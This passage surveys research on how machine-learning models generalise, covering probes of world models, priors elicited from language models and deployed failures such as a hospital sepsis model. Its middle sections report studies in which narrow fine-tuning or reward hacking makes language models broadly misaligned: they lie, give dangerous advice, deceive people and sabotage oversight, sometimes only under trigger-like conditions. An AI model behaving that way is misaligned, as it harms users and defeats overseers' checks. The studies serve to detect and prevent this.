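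Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulated supernovae poorly. When they kept the networks fixed and trained only a linear readout to predict internal energy, the error was about 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 18%, apparently because the network learned to predict the energy during the test.

A linear readout can show that information about the force is present in the network, while the probe tests whether the network uses that information when it learns a new task. An engineer who fine-tunes the whole network will deploy the fine-tuned version, including any damage from fine-tuning, so the probe is the more relevant test for that engineer.

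### Kepler's rule or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, a list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring intervals began with unrelated codes. Even after training, a linear readout recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of only about 0.86. The force depends on distance, which a network can't compute reliably from approximate positions.

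Liu and colleagues trained new transformers directly on the coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's laws need only two, because for a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration toward the sun. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A network that sees two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict the bend. A network that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue it.

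| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Kepler's and Newton's rules both fit the orbits, as in an experiment with an ambiguous training set, and the number of positions in the network's input determined which rule it learned. The networks given 100 positions learned Kepler's rule and predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing networks by prediction error would have favored Kepler's rule. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to do better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation. Their evidence is from linear readouts, so it doesn't show that these networks would pass the inductive bias probe.

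Accurate prediction and knowledge of the mechanism can each occur without the other. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports early results from an experiment in which AI systems investigate simulated universes. In six of 20 trials, the system predicted adequately without finding the right mechanism, and in three it found the mechanism but did not predict adequately. Most of the planned trials had not yet been run.

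### A line and a board game

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to walks along a line of five positions and to the board game Othello. In both settings, the pretrained models' top predictions for the next move were almost always legal. On the line, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM.

In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. These scores are hard to interpret because a transformer with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, pretraining on 20 million games left one bias almost unchanged and weakened the other. Yet when both transformers were trained to predict which colour had more tiles on the board, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues report that scores on the probe correlate with success on such tasks, but they give the correlations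 without their signs. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of ten, the pretrained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

Different boards can allow the same next moves, and a model may not need to distinguish them to predict moves. To test this, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. The other architectures showed the same pattern, so the models tend to group boards by their legal moves instead of by the full board.

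### Choosing what to test for

Vafa and colleagues found this grouping because they had thought to test for it. They acknowledge that the tester must specify a world model, and that this is a limitation for anyone trying to discover which one a network uses. Linear readouts have the same problem; Liu and colleagues, for example, found ellipses in their networks by looking for the parameters of an ellipse.

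A low score on the probe rules out one world model without identifying the right one, and even that conclusion depends on how the tester writes down the state, as in the problem of the green–blue and grue–bleen languages. The orbital datasets used linear functions of Newton's quantities. A network could instead describe each orbit by its ellipse and the planet's place on it. That description determines the planet's position and velocity, but they are not linear functions of it, so the network might still extrapolate badly from these datasets.

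A high score has limits too, because it can't rule out a grue-like rule whose condition none of the tester's inputs meets.

### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's expectations without first guessing what they are. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method that psychologists use on people. The method aims to recover a learner's prior, the probabilities the learner gives to the possible answers before seeing any data. The adapted version uses in-context learning, in which a language model receives data in its prompt and its weights stay fixed.

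In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. If it answered 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again about another man of that age. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each. The starting age matters less with each round, and the answers should settle into the model's prior for lifespans.

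To see why, let p(h) be the prior probability of answer h, and suppose that the answers already follow this distribution. The tester draws data d from p(d | h), so the data follow their overall distribution p(d). If the model then draws its next answer h′ from its updated probabilities p(h′ | d), the probability of h′ is

Σ p(d) p(h′ | d) = p(h′),

where the sum runs over all possible data. The next answers therefore follow the prior as well.

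For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and the learner's prior probability for the 75% coin is 0.8. The learner sees one toss per round. Even if the chain starts with the answer "25%", the learner answers "75%" with probability 0.66 after one round, 0.78 after two and 0.80 after three.

This works only if the learner samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, the 75% coin remains more probable than the other even after a tail (0.57 versus 0.43). A learner that always gives the most probable answer would therefore say "75%" every time, and the tester would wrongly infer a prior of 1. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the method for this reason and proposes a way to distinguish models that sample from models that answer deterministically.

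Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4 tends to expect coins to land almost always heads or almost always tails, as people do in similar experiments. They also recovered GPT-4's prior for the strength of causes and tested whether it helped predict the model's answers to further questions. For causes that produce an effect, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. These improvements are small, so they give only modest support to the recovered prior. The tester must also still choose which quantity to ask about, and a chain of questions about lifespans can't reveal an assumption about something else.

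### Prompts and fine-tuning

A bias measured through prompts may differ from the one that governs fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on invented languages whose strings follow fixed grammatical rules. In one language, a symbol can expand into "3 1" or "1 2 3". These languages could not have appeared in the pretraining data, and the researchers could tell exactly which strings were grammatical.

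The study tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 example strings from a language, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. The test measured how reliably a model gave grammatical strings higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, including ungrammatical strings only a few edits away from a grammatical one. Fine-tuning usually worked better than prompting on new strings from the same language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and they succeeded only if the language was close to the one in the examples. Changing the symbols of a language affected learning from prompts but had little effect on fine-tuning.

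Ghosh and colleagues compared the biases by correlating the probabilities that the same model gave to strings after each kind of learning. The probabilities were similar while the model had only partly learned the language, but diverged as it saw more examples and became more proficient. A prompt with a few examples may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will generalise after extensive fine-tuning. This difference also complicates the orbital experiments, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their own transformer but could only prompt the language models.

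## How language models generalise from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data for a language model usually fit more than one lesson. Suppose that in every example a user asks for some code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. A model could learn to write insecure code, or it could learn to be an assistant that harms its users. Both lessons fit the examples, so the training set is ambiguous, even if the people who collected it had only the first lesson in mind. Researchers find out which lesson a model has learned by asking it questions unrelated to code.

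### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of this kind. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits a control experiment from this study, in which the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The original tests found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this version. Giving students the flawed code they asked for doesn't harm them, so these examples still fit the narrow lesson of writing insecure code but no longer support the broad lesson of harming people.

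Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one type of answer from one domain, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

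Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, possibly in part because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the test counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

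Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than undo safety training. They also used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. These models became broadly misaligned too, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the pretrained model already represents it.

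The evidence is less consistent for data that people wrote. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from such data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Fine-tuning on the most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did fine-tuning on the most up-voted ones, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may therefore come from further training on unfamiliar text, regardless of its content.

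Superficial properties of the data, such as the length of the answers, can also affect the results of fine-tuning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they equalised the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

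### Why models learn the broad lesson

A linear model with two weights shows how training can favour the broad lesson even when the narrow one fits the data equally well. Suppose a "general harm" feature has strength s in every conversation, and a "code" feature has strength 1 in requests for code and 0 elsewhere. If the weights on these features are w₁ and w₂, the model's tendency to give a harmful answer is s·w₁ for ordinary requests and s·w₁ + w₂ for requests for code. All the training examples are harmful answers to requests for code, so any weights with s·w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit them.

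Gradient descent from zero selects the fit with the smallest squared length, as in the earlier linear examples, which here is

w₁ = s/(s² + 1), w₂ = 1/(s² + 1).

The tendency to harm on ordinary requests is then s²/(s² + 1), which is 0.5 if the two features are equally strong and 0.9 if the general feature is three times as strong. The purely narrow solution, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, fits the examples just as well, but for s = 3 its squared length is ten times that of the first solution. So a model with a strong general feature from pretraining learns mostly the broad lesson, because that takes a smaller change in the weights.

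Real language models are not linear, so researchers have to compare the two solutions by experiment. In 2026, Soligo, Turner and others reported that the broad solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size rose and fell during training. If some schedule had led to a narrow solution, one run would have fitted the financial advice at least as well as another while giving clearly better answers to general questions.

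They found no such run. Differences of this kind shrank as they added test questions, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. This agrees with the report by Soligo, Turner and others, but it shows only that varying the step size does not lead to a narrow solution. As Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues say, the runs could all have ended in the same broad solution or in different broad ones.

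Wang and colleagues looked for the general feature itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one. Ten of them controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening the most effective one, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining text, which supports the idea that the broad lesson was available before fine-tuning.

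Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the explanation that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning prompts, using the activity each prompt produced in the original model. After fine-tuning, answers were less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations, compared with −0.07 for the original models. When they instead prompted a model to act as an evil persona, harmfulness did not fall with distance.

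The figure of −0.73 overstates how well the answer to a single prompt could be predicted, because Li and colleagues calculated it from scores averaged over up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the best layer of each network. They have other evidence that the broad lesson depends on the data. Changing the format of the examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also compared the directions in which fine-tuning shifted one model's internal activity. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

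A single feature that training activates on every prompt can't explain these results. The toxic persona feature could still contribute if it became more active on prompts that resemble the training data. In that case, generalisation ranges from narrow to broad, and a fine-tuned model usually falls somewhere in between.

### Broad lessons from harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In an experiment published in December 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which the assistant names a bird, always using one of 208 American bird names that appeared in a book of 1838 and have since gone out of use. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer like someone from the nineteenth century". GPT-4.1 learned the broad rule and took on a nineteenth-century persona in other conversations.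 *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was much weaker in models with publicly available weights.

Even a dataset whose examples are all harmless can cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. The model became misaligned on general questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. A filter that checks each example for harmful content would miss this problem, because it lies in what the model associates with such tastes.

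### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can produce ambiguous examples without anyone writing them. A model that learns to program usually gets a reward when its code passes a set of tests. It gets the same reward if it reward hacks, meaning it finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. From this it may learn only to exploit these tests, or to cheat whenever it can. Both would earn the same reward in training, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level do in CoinRun.

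In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning became misaligned in other situations. They then trained it further on human preferences, the usual way of making a model behave well. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model remained misaligned in some contexts.

Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after their model learned reward hacking on real coding tasks, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Deception and sabotage are more like cheating on a test than praising Nazis is, so the model seems to have learned something broader than reward hacking but narrower than general misalignment. The two groups used different models, tasks and tests, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

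### Changing the lesson by changing the context

The educational control suggests a way to influence what a model learns without removing any examples. Tan and colleagues call it inoculation prompting. They add to each training example an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

The simplest experiment used short mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When GPT-4.1 was trained on this data without an added instruction, it learned both habits and applied them to other kinds of questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. The training answers were the same each time, so the difference in which habit spread came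 from the instruction.

Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction. So a mostly narrow solution exists, and ordinary fine-tuning can reach it if the examples have a different context.

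The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. If a model gives the correct next word probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to that word's score is p − 1. A Spanish word with probability 0.01 produces a slope of −0.99. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the slope is only −0.1, so gradient descent pushes the model much less towards speaking Spanish in general.

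Several experiments support this explanation. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection. An instruction that relied on an invented association, such as a character named Bob who speaks Spanish, worked only after the model had learned the association. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and others, 2025) found that instructions which produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions before training, using little compute. But a suitable instruction may be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to produce the harmful behaviour often fail to do so, possibly because the original model refuses.

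Inoculation can also leave a model with a grue-like rule that makes it behave badly only under certain conditions, so ordinary tests miss it. Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational control with GPT-4.1 and found clear misalignment when the test questions shared features with the training prompts. They found the same pattern after inoculation, after mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, and after training on harmful examples and then on up to 10,000 harmless ones. When GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25.0% when the questions came in a form that resembled the training data.

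The two-weight model gives a simple reason for this. If we add ordinary requests with helpful answers, s·w₁ must be 0, and the only remaining fit is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The harmless examples correct the model's behaviour on similar requests but leave its behaviour on requests for code unchanged. Clarke and colleagues propose a similar model and found that the same examples can have almost no effect in one training set and a strong effect in another. Someone who checks one part of the training data in isolation can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about it.

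These interventions still help. They often remove misalignment from ordinary conversations, and they make it less frequent elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues also found that less misalignment remained when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

### Forecasting misalignment from the data

All these results came from testing models after training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome from the dataset before training. They built a benchmark from 17 language models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each forecast is the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode more common.

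To find the true outcomes, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, asking each question 20 times. They counted a failure mode as having emerged if the model chose the bad answer significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes in that model.

Their forecaster uses four numbers, all available before training:

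- α, how often this failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- γ, a score for how coherently the dataset encourages this failure mode;
- B, the highest such score for any of the 16 failure modes;
- b, how often the model already chooses the bad answer.

To get γ, one language model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second language model reads the report and some of the examples, and gives the score. The forecaster then converts each of the four numbers into standard deviations from its average and calculates

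z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b, with a forecast of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The forecast is 12% if all four numbers are average, and 48% if γ and B are both one standard deviation higher. B is the largest of the γ scores, so the two are almost interchangeable, and a forecaster without γ does equally well. The negative weight on γ therefore doesn't mean that encouraging a failure makes it less likely. The large weight on B is consistent with research on emergent misalignment, in which a dataset that strongly encourages one kind of bad behaviour tends to produce several.

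Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five stronger ones, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using datasets that were also new to it. The forecaster therefore had to extrapolate to both stronger models and new datasets. A developer who has results from old models and wants to train a better one is in a similar position.

The forecaster made predictions for 426 test cases. Given one case in which the failure emerged and one in which it did not, it assigned the failure a higher probability in the first case 80.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, 69.7% of its yes-or-no predictions were right. Its mean squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of cases in which the failure emerged.

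Leading language models did much worse when they read only a description of the case and 100 training examples. They ranked the two kinds of case correctly between 48% and 65% of the time, and models predicting their own behaviour did so only 45% of the time. Showing forecasters how weaker models behaved after training on the same data raised accuracy to between 72% and 76%.

The forecaster is better at judging datasets than at judging models. Reading the data improves the ranking of cases from 70% to 80% when the failure mode is fixed, but adds almost nothing when the dataset is fixed, because then only b can distinguish one model from another. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

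They also had to choose how to combine the four numbers. Flexible methods, such as small neural networks and collections of decision trees, can represent curves and interactions that the linear formula can't. The table shows how often each kind of method ranked a pair of cases correctly.

| Test cases | Linear formula | Flexible methods |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets, weaker models | 92% | up to 95% |
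| Each weaker model in turn left out of training | 80% | 78–80% |
| New datasets, stronger models | 79% | 74–77% |

Chen and colleagues chose the linear formula using the leave-one-out test in the second row, before they looked at the stronger models. An ordinary validation test, with new data but familiar models, would have led them to a flexible method. They attribute the linear formula's better extrapolation to its strong inductive bias. It extrapolated better even though statistical checks showed that the true relationship is not linear for three of the four inputs. However, the advantage is small, the standard error of the main result is nearly three percentage points, and the five stronger models provide only 27 combinations of model and dataset.

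Like the models it judges, the forecaster therefore relies on an assumption about unobserved cases, in this case that stronger models respond to data in roughly the way weaker ones did. The test supports this assumption for five models, all weaker than the language models Chen and colleagues used as rival forecasters. Extending the assumption to a much more capable model would be a further induction.

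The forecasts also concern multiple-choice answers, which may not match behaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their system to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations. Models trained on the remaining 756 gave fewer bad multiple-choice answers than models trained on all 1,000. But for GPT-4.1, deleting the same number of examples at random reduced bad answers even more. Long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 also showed no clear benefit from the filtering.

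The benchmark covers 16 failure modes that someone had already named. A nineteenth-century persona is not among them, so a forecaster with a perfect score on the benchmark could still have failed to predict the effect of the bird names.

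## Stress tests and the record of deployed systems

Anyone who makes a forecast from a dataset assumes that training on the same data twice would produce much the same model. But training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the examples. In the earlier model with two weights and one training example, two starting points led to different perfect fits, which give 0 and 6 at the new input (2, −1).

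In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. For the experiments in the 2020 preprint, they trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out accuracy, and then compared them on stress tests, whose inputs differ from the training data in some chosen way.

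### Equal scores, different models

One test used 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, trained on ImageNet. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Chance in the choice of test pictures can't explain a spread that wide, because even testing each copy on its own random sample of 50,000 pictures would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.18 points.

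D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. The copies had almost identical accuracy, between 0.960 and 0.965. In the stress test, the correlation between a copy's answers and the actual proportions of men and women in the occupations mentioned ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some copies therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The researchers also found differences between copies of a medical network when they tested them on photographs of the retina from a type of camera absent from the training data.

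Pretraining does not remove the problem. Fine-tuned copies of BiT, an image model pretrained on a much larger collection of pictures, also differed from one another more on some stress tests than on ordinary tests. Few organisations could afford to repeat the pretraining of a leading language model 50 times, but repeating the fine-tuning is cheaper. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did this, but they varied the step size as well as the random seed, so their results don't isolate the effect of the seed. The differences between their runs mostly shrank when the test had more questions, so a short stress test can make similar models look different.

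Comparing seeds shows where copies disagree, but it can miss errors they all share. If every training picture predates t, all 50 copies could depend on the date in the same way, and the comparison would not reveal this before they all failed. An engineer can also choose the copy that does best on pixelated pictures, but that copy may not do best in fog.

### Animals at a new site

Records of deployed systems cover conditions that nobody thought to test. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), an opinion article in PLOS Biology, describes a network that identifies animals in pictures from camera traps, which passing animals trigger. Its developers trained it on over 3 million pictures from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but only about 36% accurate in the worst case on other datasets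 from the same region.

A deer at a new site is still a deer, so the same-rule assumption presumably held. The same-distribution assumption failed because distance, angle, background and mix of species all vary between sites. But the taxi passenger also took rides unlike her earlier ones and still did fairly well, because she had found the right rule. The network had probably learned a rule that fitted the 18 studies but depended on their surroundings, in which case the simple-rule assumption failed too.

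Three million pictures may not be enough to prevent this, because the network has only 18 examples of any property that differs between studies and stays the same within each one. More pictures from the same 18 studies would not add examples, and they could make the problem harder to notice, because a held-out test would draw from the same studies. If 1% of the test pictures came from a place where accuracy is 36%, the overall score would fall only from 97% to 96.4%.

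O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also cite a study of bird flocks in which the models with the highest standard scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand. They want scientists to publish their test pictures with their accuracy figures, state where they expect those figures to hold, and let users try a model on their own labelled data. For now, they consider a test on data from the intended deployment the only true evaluation. This is good advice for someone studying animals in a particular forest, but the test pictures will still be older than the pictures the network has to label, so the user must assume that the forest stays the same in the relevant respects.

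### A warning system in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs stop working properly, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells software for medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A model that assigned scores at random would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

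In 2021, Andrew Wong and others reported an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, well below the company's own figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of this version. In the lowest-scoring test, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces a weighted sum of patient data with a large collection of decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using records of their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on the same patients, using 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For the second row of the table, they set each version's alarm threshold so that it caught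 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though each site had adjusted the model to its own patients. On the company's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

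A change in how common sepsis is can alter what an alarm means. At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the other patients. Out of 10,000 visits, that gives 384 correct alarms and about 1,123 false ones, so about 25% of alarms are correct. If only 1.8% of visits involved sepsis, as at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, the same detection and error rates would give 108 correct alarms and about 1,178 false ones. Only 8% of alarms would then be correct. The mix of patients has changed, so the same-distribution assumption has failed. The same-rule assumption has failed with it, because a patient with a given score now has a lower risk. (MetroHealth's actual figure was 20%, since the model had a lower error rate there.)

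The correct answer can also change because people define it differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. They had trained it on Sepsis-3, a common research definition, and its AUROC was 0.89 under that definition. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

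A sepsis model can also learn to detect signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. This shortcut would work on past records, but an alarm is of little use to a doctor who has already acted. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, which may be one reason it did badly. For the second version, Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the doctor ordered a lactic acid test, a common step in checking for sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with this cutoff, but did not change when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff. The model therefore does not seem to depend on every sign of a doctor's suspicion.

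### Which failures people report, and why they happened

Published cases are a poor guide to how often systems fail, because researchers have more reason to write about a surprising failure than about a model that works as expected, and companies have more reason to publicise success. One outside test of Epic's first version found an AUROC of 0.83 and another found 0.47, so someone who read only one of them could have thought the model worked well or thought it useless. Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four health systems, while Epic said in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using it.

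It is also hard to find out why a system failed. Wong and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the first version's poor results: its use of antibiotics as predictors, the outcome labels, and limited ability to generalise to other hospitals. These are plausible, but the designers of the second version changed the type of model, added local adjustment and tried to fix the earlier problems all at once, so we can't tell from its better results which change mattered. Finding out would require changing one thing at a time, as in the experiments with ambiguous training sets, but hospitals rarely have a reason to run an inferior model for that purpose.

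### Simulated universes with new physics

Researchers know exactly what they changed in a simulation. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on simulated universes that follow the standard model of cosmology, then fine-tuned them on ones with additional physics. The networks had to estimate properties of each universe from a summary of how its matter clumps at different scales. These properties included σ₈, which measures how strongly matter clumps.

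The standard simulations treated neutrinos, which are extremely light particles, as massless, so weak clumping at small scales was evidence of a low σ₈. Neutrinos with mass also weaken this clumping, so in the new universes the same evidence could mean a low σ₈, heavy neutrinos or some of both. The relation between the input and the correct σ₈ had changed. Neutrino mass, which had the same role as the date in the grue problem, was zero in every pretraining simulation, so no amount of pretraining data could have revealed the change.

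Krishnaraj and colleagues summarized the distribution of matter in two ways. With the summary that is more sensitive to σ₈ and neutrino mass, pretrained networks estimated both quantities worse than networks trained only on the new universes, especially when there were few new simulations to train on. Fine-tuning on 50 new simulations reversed the direction in which a network's estimate of σ₈ responded to small-scale clumping. They infer that the network had to unlearn the connection it had learned in pretraining.

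Yet pretraining reduced the total error across the estimated quantities. A cosmologist who chose a network by total error would have picked the pretrained one and got worse estimates of the one new quantity. With the other summary, which contains less information about neutrinos, pretraining did not cause this harm, and it cut the number of new simulations needed for a given total error almost tenfold. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new final part did the most damage, because the frozen part stayed fitted to the standard model. These networks learned about neutrino mass from labelled examples, which is easier than detecting new physics they were not trained to find.

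### Predictions that change what they predict

A network's predictions can change how patients are treated, and deployment then makes the new cases different from the old ones. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection, which researchers identify by a doctor's orders for a culture and antibiotics. Suppose an alarm prompts a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are already failing for another reason, the orders can make the patient meet the definition, and the alarm counts as correct. If the antibiotics work before any organ is affected, the patient never meets the definition, and a useful alarm counts as false.

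Such effects may have influenced the comparison of the two Epic versions. The first version ran silently, while the second sent alarms to doctors, so only the second could affect the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at every site, which is evidence against a large overall effect, although the two kinds of effect could partly cancel out. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their model before the hospitals considered using it and hiding the scores from doctors throughout. This makes their AUROC easier to interpret, but they couldn't measure what would happen once doctors saw the scores.

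A simple calculation shows how a prediction can undermine itself. Suppose 30% of a town catches flu in a year without a forecast. If the health office publishes a forecast p, people take precautions, and the actual rate becomes 0.30 − 0.5p. The office predicts each year that last year's rate will recur:

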